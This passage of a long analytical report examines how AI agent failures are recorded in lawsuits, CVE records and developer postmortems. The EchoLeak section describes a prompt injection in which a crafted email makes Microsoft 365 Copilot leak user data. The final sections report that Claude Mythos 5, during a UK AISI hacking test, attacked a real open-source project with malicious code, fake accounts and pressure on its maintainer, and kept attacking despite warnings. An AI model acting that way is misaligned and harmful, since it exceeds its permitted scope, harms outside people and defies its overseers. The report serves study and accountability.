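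The public still has the complaints, the companies' arguments for dismissal, the judge's 2025 order and the settlement notice. No court will now decide in those cases whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths. The settlement is not an admission or evidence that the allegations were weak, since a company has more reason to settle when a trial would expose damaging documents. If companies often settle for that reason, the cases with the most informative evidence are the least likely to reach a judgment.

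### Rulings on agents that act

The most important ruling so far on an agent that uses tools concerns permission rather than a malfunction. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them for the user. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

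The case turned on how the product works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out:

1. The user tells the assistant what to do on Amazon's website.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and return instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries them out. It alone communicates with Amazon's servers.

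The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed the website. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI assistant.

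| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants Amazon a preliminary injunction | Bars Comet's assistant from customers' accounts, because Amazon is likely to win |
| March 17 | The Ninth Circuit pauses the injunction | The assistant can keep shopping during the appeal |
| August 4 | The Ninth Circuit cancels the injunction | Amazon is unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far |
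| September 10 | The Ninth Circuit rejects a further request from Amazon | The August ruling stands |
| September 21 | Amazon files an amended complaint | New allegations |
| December 1 (date of report) | The trial judge removes some of Amazon's claims | Those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead |

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause in March, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the September decision, and Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported the latest order. Cataloguing the March injunction as "court finds agent broke hacking law" would have been wrong even in March, because a preliminary injunction rests on a forecast of who will win. By August the forecast had reversed. The December order lets Amazon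 try to prove its claims about the mobile assistant, so it does not settle the facts either.

The appeal judges limited their ruling to the word "access" in the hacking laws and to "the record before us". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for harm, such as Moffatt's). They also noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. The ruling would therefore give little guidance if the wholesaler sued its vendor.

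In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the reasoning means for people who use such agents. If the users are the ones accessing the website, Amazon might sue them, and the court expressly left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its own users. In Moffatt, the company that put the chatbot on its website was responsible. Both decisions treat someone other than the AI system as responsible for what it does, but who that is depends on the product's design and the law at issue.

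The Perplexity rulings contain more technical detail than Moffatt because the judges had to know which machine sent the requests to decide who accessed Amazon's computers. That detail is still open to challenge. In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued that the panel had not deferred to the trial court's findings of fact, according to *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026). In its amended complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports. If Amazon proves this allegation, the best available account of how a commercial agent works will need correcting. At a hearing on November 20, the judge also suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable, according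 to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026).

In September 2026 Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, from its store without going to court, and showed Muse's users a popup about Amazon's terms. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Constantin could report both positions, but no court will examine either unless one of the companies sues.

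### A record that grows because judges see the error

Judges rarely see an AI agent at work, but they do see court filings that cite cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material that generative AI invented, mostly fake citations. The list includes a decision if the court explicitly found, or implied, that a party had relied on such material, but an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and calls this a judgment call.

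The list held 116 cases when Willison (2025), a software developer, linked to it on May 25, 2025, and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor whose blog analyses the list, gives a count of 2,184 for October 10, including 1,492 from the United States. The list gained about five cases a day between the last two dates, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

The list grows quickly because this kind of error is easier to discover and make public than most AI failures. A judge or opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and a case missing from every legal database is hard to explain away. The evidence is already in the court's file, and the judge can describe the error in a public decision without the consent of the person who made it or the AI company.

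*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem of AI-invented citations famous. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six invented decisions. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the fake decisions. As in *Moffatt*, the judge did not need to know why the system had produced a false answer.

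It is less certain that AI produced a fake citation than that the citation is fake. Courts often infer AI use from a fake citation, since people seldom invent cases by hand. In one Australian appeal on the list, the judges wrote only that a man without a lawyer had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT, and Charlotin marks the tool as "implied". Another early entry, from Manchester, rests on a report in a legal newspaper, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any formal decision exists.

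The count cannot show how often AI tools invent citations or whether they are improving. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms for the summer said they used AI, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the cases on the list involve people who represent themselves, and nobody counts how many of them draft filings with a chatbot. Error rates come from tests. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found invented or false answers in 17% to 33% of responses from legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. Those figures cover answers to test questions, and a careful lawyer would correct many of the errors before filing.

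Judges can also miss their own mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of a law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction and sent the case to another judge. It attributed the errors to the lower court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". A researcher who searches rulings for the phrase "AI agent" would find this case but would have to leave it out, because the tool had only drafted text.

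## EchoLeak: what a CVE record contains

Security teams use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE record requires only a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. Unlike a lawsuit, which needs someone with a loss to recover, it can document an agent's weakness before anyone suffers harm.

On June 11, 2025, the startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. A crafted email could make the assistant leak the recipient's data to an attacker. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The victim did not have to click on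 anything in the email but did have to use Copilot, which, as Kumar and colleagues note, retrieved the malicious content during an interaction that the user had started.

### Who assigns the identifier

The CVE Program is a voluntary international scheme. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains it with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The program authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are software vendors that number flaws in their own products, but open-source projects, research firms and national response teams can also take part.

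The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, 2026, give the authority with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an identifier. That authority is usually the product's vendor, so the company responsible for a flaw tends to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability and how to describe it.

A finder who disagrees has more leverage after publishing the flaw. If the flaw is public and the vendor refuses to assign it a CVE number or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the program must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure.

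Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's CVE number itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the dates of Aim Labs' report and of the fix. The other dates below come from Fortune's timestamp, the copy of the record in the public vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2025), and the change logs in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
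| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| April 9 | Microsoft reserves the identifier |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix |
| June 11, 12:00 UTC | Fortune publishes Goldman's article |
| June 11, 13:22 UTC | Microsoft publishes the CVE record |
| July 10 | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own severity score |
| August 4 | The record gains a link to Aim Labs' report |
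| February 2026 | Microsoft changes the weakness type |

For almost eight weeks, the record linked only to Microsoft's advisory. The rules also forbid naming the finder in the description, so someone who started from the record would have had to search elsewhere for Aim Labs' account. The link added in August leads to Aim's site, but Cato Networks, a security company, now hosts the report.

### The fields of the record

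The rules require a CVE record to include a description, at least one affected product, the vulnerability's type or cause, and a public reference. A severity score is optional.

| Field | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Description | "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, injection |
| Affected product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, version "-" |
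| Severity | 9.3 out of 10, critical |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service |
| References | Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' report |

The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaw types. Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection, and later replaced it with the broader CWE-74, which covers injection of any kind. Neither is specific to language models, although the catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since late 2024. Prompt injection means planting text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

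The version field is a dash because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers do not install numbered versions of it. For ordinary software, this field is often the most useful one because administrators can compare it with the version they have installed. Here, researchers cannot even use it to identify which state of the service had the flaw.

The severity score follows a published formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Microsoft and the NVD, which the US standards agency NIST runs, applied the same version of it and disagreed. Both gave the flaw the highest ratings for ease of attack:

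8.22 × 0.85 (over a network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.85 (no user interaction) = 3.9

They differed on the impact. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something, and judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. That gives an impact of 4.7, against the NVD's 3.6. The formula adds the two parts and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the damage spreads, then rounds up:

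- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.3, critical
- NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5, high

The record contains the ratings but not the reasons for them, so a reader cannot tell who was right about the spread. Both parties' rating of "none" for user interaction is also debatable, because somebody had to be using Copilot. If Microsoft had counted that as interaction, its score would have been 8.2, below the threshold of 9 for a critical flaw.

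CISA added its own assessment, which rates exploitation as "none", meaning that it knew of no attacks and no public proof of concept. CISA first rated the technical impact as partial, then changed the rating to total three days later. The record contains no explanation for the change.

CVE records often come with an EPSS score as well, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EchoLeak's score was 0.65% in about February 2026 and 7.2% on November 16, when it was higher than the scores of 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers about 18 months before the November score, so the score is of little use as a forecast of harm.

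According to Microsoft's advisory, as copied in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) on the Russian-language vulnerability site exploitDog, Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw, users had nothing to do, and the CVE was published for transparency. The advisory marks the flaw as not exploited but does not explain how Microsoft checked or how far back its logs went. Much of this is standard text. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory for a later Copilot flaw, has the same paragraph about mitigation and transparency.

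### The record, the finder's report and a later paper

Aim Labs' report is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), followed three months after the disclosure. The table compares what the three documents offer someone studying agent failures.

| Question | CVE record | Ravia | Reddy and Gujral |
|---|---|---|---|
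| What could the agent reach? | Not stated; the score implies a serious loss of confidential data | Sensitive data from the assistant's context | Sensitive data from the victim's Copilot session |
| What part did the model play? | "Ai command injection" | A technique that may also work on other chatbots and agents | Its normal helpfulness became the means of leaking data |
| Was anyone harmed? | CISA knew of no exploitation | The team disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft | Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication, which prevented harm |

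Ravia and the later paper cover permissions much better than the CVE record does, because an attack that steals data is interesting only if the agent can reach the data. Ezell and colleagues cite Aim Labs' work when they warn that attackers can exploit agents with more tool access than their task needs, a lesson nobody could have drawn from the CVE record. But an account of what an attacker could reach doesn't list the permissions Copilot had or show which ones an administrator could have removed.

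The model is the hardest part to study. Only Microsoft could confirm which model version and standing instructions Copilot was using when Aim Labs tested it. Microsoft has since fixed the service, so outsiders cannot repeat the original test or check whether another model would have resisted the email. A flaw in installed software is easier to study because researchers can keep an old copy.

All the documents indicate that nobody exploited the flaw in the wild, but they depend on few observers. Aim Labs knew what its own team had done, and Microsoft had the server logs. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* repeats Microsoft's statement, and Reddy and Gujral rely on the published analyses. Microsoft is probably right, since it has strong reasons to look and a false denial would damage it if a victim came forward. However, victims were unlikely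 to come forward because the attack could extract data without the user's knowledge. The attack was also possible from some unknown date before January 2025 until May.

### Why a "real-world" exploit can be a demonstration

The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Kumar and colleagues note the title but classify the event as demonstrated capability, because no source shows that a customer was harmed.

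The two descriptions are compatible. The paper's "real-world" refers to the target, a commercial product that companies were using. Researchers had shown many prompt injections against test systems, but Aim Labs got past this product's defences. The registry's "realized" refers to the consequence of an attack, so under its rules a proof of concept against a live product is still a demonstration. A researcher who searched paper titles for "real-world" would wrongly group EchoLeak with actual thefts.

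EchoLeak is good evidence that Copilot's defences had a gap, because Microsoft accepted the finding, assigned it a CVE number and fixed the flaw. But it doesn't show how often attackers steal data through AI assistants. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in only 2 of 199 records of responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities.

### What the system leaves out

#### Errors with no attacker

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this definition, neither the wholesaler's misread reminders nor the agent's mistake at PocketOS is a vulnerability.

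A setting that made an agent's mistake worse might sometimes qualify for a CVE record. Under the CVE rules, assigners should treat default settings with surprising or poorly documented security effects as vulnerabilities. One could argue that this covered the token in the PocketOS case, since Railway conceded that its page for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. A CVE record for the token would leave out the agent's decision to use it. By contrast, assigners should not give a CVE number to a well-documented setting that an authorised user has changed. If an Amazon engineer had configured Kiro to act without asking, that choice would not merit a CVE record, regardless of what Kiro then deleted.

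#### Weaknesses of models

A CVE record must name at least one product that is, or may be, affected. This requirement is awkward for weaknesses that language models share, such as their tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVEs usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. Similarly, a working group that drafted guidance on AI products said that most issues arise in applications of models, according to minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the program.

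The argument is practical, since a vendor can fix an application's access to email more easily than it can remove a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. But EchoLeak's identifier is assigned to Copilot, and Ravia suggests that the same kind of attack may work on other assistants. No field in the record would lead their users to check. The rules also advise against assigning an identifier just because an attack can get around an imperfect detection technique. A better way of slipping instructions past a filter would therefore not ordinarily get its own identifier, unless the filter was fundamentally ineffective or had a specific flaw.

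#### Flaws that vendors decline to number

OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company assigns identifiers mainly to flaws in software it distributes, such as programs that users install, and will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". The policy covers only vulnerabilities found outside the company's standard internal security processes. It excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and hallucinations, for which OpenAI has other reporting channels.

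Under this policy, a flaw like EchoLeak in an assistant that runs on OpenAI's servers would probably get no identifier from the company, even though customers would have lost the same data. The finder could publish the details and ask the CVE program to have another authority assign an identifier, but few practical reasons to do so would remain once the vendor had fixed the flaw.

#### Hosted services fixed without notice

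Cloud providers traditionally did not disclose a flaw unless customers had to act. A year before EchoLeak, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would start issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. The post cites a rule that the CVE program had recently introduced and that is still in force: authorities should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm *or* requires action or a risk assessment by others. A flaw that the vendor has already fixed can still meet the first condition.

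"Should" means a recommendation in these rules, so a vendor that silently fixes a hosted agent does not break them. Under a stricter rule, the type of technology, such as cloud or AI, must not be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. OpenAI's general exclusion of server-side issues is hard to reconcile with that rule, although the word "generally" allows exceptions.

Microsoft's promise is also limited to critical flaws. The NVD scored EchoLeak 7.5, which is in the "high" band, below "critical". Microsoft has its own severity ratings and might have published the record anyway, but publication can depend heavily on a judgement that outsiders cannot check. Less serious Copilot flaws could have been found and fixed without any public record.

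### Changes at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in CVE records and has traditionally added a severity score, a weakness type and product codes that let software match a flaw to a company's systems. It fell behind on this work in 2024. In April 2025 NIST stopped giving priority to flaws published before 2018 and marked them as "deferred". In April 2026 it limited routine analysis to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the federal government uses, and critical software. Other records still appear but may wait indefinitely for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organization that assigned the CVE has supplied one.

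The volume of records explains the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher, who counted 48,171 new CVEs in 2025, or 132 a day. The average rose to 174 a day in the first months of 2026, and Gamblin forecast about 70,000 for the year.

For people who study agents, the main loss is an independent severity score. The NVD analysed EchoLeak within a month and lowered its severity from critical to high. For a similar flaw disclosed today, the vendor's score might be the only one. Vendors can score a flaw too high or too low, so a catalogue that sorts agent vulnerabilities by severity would increasingly reflect how each company scores its flaws.

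### Counting CVE records for agents

A CVE record has no field for "AI agent", so anyone who wants a count of agent vulnerabilities has to classify the records. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts disclosures from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, which are unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. It does this with a system of several AI agents that follows an actor-critic pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another checks it. EchoLeak would presumably fall under adversarial AI, and an ordinary coding error in a machine learning library under the supply chain. None of the categories is specific to agents, and a flaw in an agent framework (software for building agents) or in a tool server (a program that gives agents access to a service such as email) could belong to any of them, so the totals would not show how many vulnerabilities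 agents have.

Automated classification can handle tens of thousands of records, but the descriptions it relies on give little detail. EchoLeak's description includes the word "Ai", but the description of CVE-2026-42824, the later Copilot flaw, mentions only command injection in M365 Copilot. A search for "AI" or "prompt injection" would miss it, and a classifier would have to identify Copilot as an AI product. Counting by weakness type is also unreliable, since EchoLeak's type changed eight months after publication.

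The program's counting rules also affect the total. Suppose 50 tool servers all let a crafted request read private files. The rules call for one identifier if the servers share the same faulty code, and 50 if their developers made the same mistake independently. Assigners who cannot tell whether the servers share code are advised to issue separate identifiers. The risk to users could be the same in each case.

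Vendors' policies determine which flaws can appear in CVE counts. If Microsoft and OpenAI each fixed ten critical flaws like EchoLeak on their own servers in one year, and both followed their published policies, Microsoft would add ten records and OpenAI few or none. Ranking companies by their number of agent CVEs would then make Microsoft look less secure because it discloses more.

Which failures get recorded also depends heavily on what researchers choose to examine. Aim Labs found EchoLeak because it was looking for ways to attack Copilot, and there are no records for products that nobody probes. A few dedicated people can account for much of what the public knows. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, a single security blog is the first source for 75 of the 336 records (22%) in which a generative system acted.

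AI tools are now increasing the amount of searching for software flaws. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers said open-source maintainers were struggling with duplicate and false reports, many of them written by AI. Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security noted that a finding becomes a CVE record only after human review and coordination, so the number of published records may grow more slowly than the number of discoveries. Gamblin argued that the growth in CVEs comes partly from more organisations reporting flaws, and that more CVEs do not automatically mean more risk.

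The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also describes a six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software, after a person has validated each one. They could not number flaws in products whose vendor is already a numbering authority, so the pilot would not give outsiders a way around Microsoft's or OpenAI's decisions about their own assistants. It could add many records for open-source projects that have no numbering authority, which probably include many agent frameworks and tool servers. A jump in these projects' CVE counts during the pilot would be weak evidence that they had become less secure, because far more people and machines would be reading their code.

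## Anthropic's postmortems: what a developer can reconstruct

Outsiders learned how EchoLeak worked from the researchers who found it, because Microsoft's record contains little detail. Many failures of hosted AI services involve no security flaw for researchers to find. Users notice only that the answers have got worse, and the developer may be the only party that can explain why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published explanations in September 2025 and April 2026, after users complained about Claude and about Claude Code, its coding agent. In October 2026 it analysed a different kind of failure, in which one of its models attacked a real software project during a test.

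### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints of August and early September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, though the fix took until September 18 to reach every platform | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
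| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

The misrouted requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests to those servers. The corrupted output came from a configuration error that sometimes made words likely that should have been very unlikely. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

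The compiler bug took the longest chain of reasoning to explain:

1. To write the next word, the model calculates a probability for every candidate and picks from the likeliest ones. Several chips share the calculation.
2. Some steps used less precise numbers than others, so the chips could disagree about which candidate was the likeliest, and that candidate could disappear.
3. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 in one particular setting and added a workaround.
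4. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the imprecision, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. No customer could have worked this out from the model's answers alone.

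Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, and it gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected the increase with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. This last reason flatters the company but is plausible, and it means that even the operator did not have free access to the transcripts.

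### Who holds the denominator

Anthropic's figures for the misrouting differ greatly depending on what it divides by. The share of Sonnet 4 requests was 0.8% for most of August, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one request sent to the wrong server. The two figures are compatible because a coding agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who made 45 of them would be hit at least once with a probability of

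1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 30%

Misrouting was uneven. The rate rose sharply at the end of the month, and follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad answers. The rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's.

Before it published these numbers, Anthropic described the fault more mildly. On September 9, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, copied a notice in which Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests and ended on September 4. That estimate was fair for most of August, but it would have misled a Claude Code user who worked through the last weekend of the month. Anthropic also did not finish rolling out the fix to its own platform until September 16.

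Someone outside the company could have counted complaints on social media, but would not have known how many requests there were or which server had answered each one. Without the server records, individual failures are also hard to explain. Suppose the bicycle parts wholesaler's invoice agent ran on Sonnet 4 and misread the payment reminders at the end of August. Suppose also that the right servers misread 1% of invoice folders and the wrong ones 3% (both numbers are invented). In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, those servers would have caused 36% of all misreadings (0.48 of the 1.32 misread per 100 folders). Earlier in the month they would have caused about 2%. Only Anthropic could check which server had handled the wholesaler's folder.

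An incident database would record almost none of this, because Anthropic's postmortem reports how many requests went wrong but names no injured party and documents no serious consequence. If a misrouted request ruined someone's project, the public record probably shows it, if at all, as a coding agent's mistake with no known cause.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, the complaints were about Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model. Ezell and colleagues would class these changes as system factors.

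| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but somewhat weaker answers |
| Claude Code deleted older reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent forgot why it had done things |
| A new instruction told the model to write less | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation of coding quality |

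The bug that deleted the model's reasoning is the most useful part for anyone who studies agents. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so it can see why it edited a file or called a tool. To reduce costs, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later step. The agent kept working with less and less information about its own plan, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. An investigator who had only the user's account could easily have blamed the model.

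The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce internally, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get.

Unlike the earlier postmortem, the 2026 one does not give the share of users or sessions affected by any of the three changes, though Anthropic could presumably count the sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It is easier to check in another respect, because it quotes the instruction to write less, which capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100. Anyone with access to the models could run the same tasks with and without that instruction. The fault that deleted reasoning cannot be tested this way because the faulty version is gone.

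Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the models had not changed. But this doesn't mean that Anthropic never knowingly made Claude Code weaker. It made medium effort the default because the answers came faster, even though its own tests had found medium slightly worse. It announced the new default in the product and later called the decision the wrong tradeoff.

In both years Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for the delay: early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. In 2025 it had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems. These may well have worked for server faults, but they did not catch changes to the coding agent. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for leaving users to assume for seven weeks that the problem was their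 own. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts six weeks of complaints. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, after it had undone all three changes, the first of them 16 days earlier.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models, including their ability to hack. In late July 2026, it was running a hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters off. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real, unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding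 assistants. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On July 28, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it disclosed the incident a week later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions that OpenAI and Anthropic models took in attempts to hack outsiders. It adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that the researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

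The follow-up focused mainly on that uncertainty. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23, 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's analysis is titled *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

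### Replaying the attack

Both organisations used replay, which means restarting an agent from a recorded point and letting it continue. Researchers do this many times because a model can act differently each time. If they change one thing at the starting point and the rate of some behaviour changes, that change is probably a cause. A commenter on Hacker News had proposed this kind of test for the PocketOS deletion, but it requires the transcript and access to the model.

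Järviniemi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work so far with a summary, and the researchers had the software write one at this point.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.
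3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its tool calls, so nobody real could come to harm.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules of the test and whether it would hurt a real person.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. After a section telling it not to attack was added to the summary, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

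The null result is strong evidence against the simplest excuse for the model, that it would have stopped if it had known its target was real. But when every run ends in an attack, the attack rate can't show whether a piece of information made the model slightly more hesitant. The edits were also in a summary that described the plan already under way, so the experiment tested whether the model would abandon an attack, not whether it would begin one.

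An explicit order not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Kumari and other journalists reported that the model ignored repeated warnings, which is true of information about the target but could give the impression that nothing worked. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate under the order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range would be too high for an agent with access to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would usually come from the developer or user rather than in a summary, where the model might give it more weight.

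Anthropic's replays had the same main result. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's because the two teams restarted the model in different ways. Kumari also does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how precise the figure is. It could be 5 runs out of 6 or 83 out of 100.

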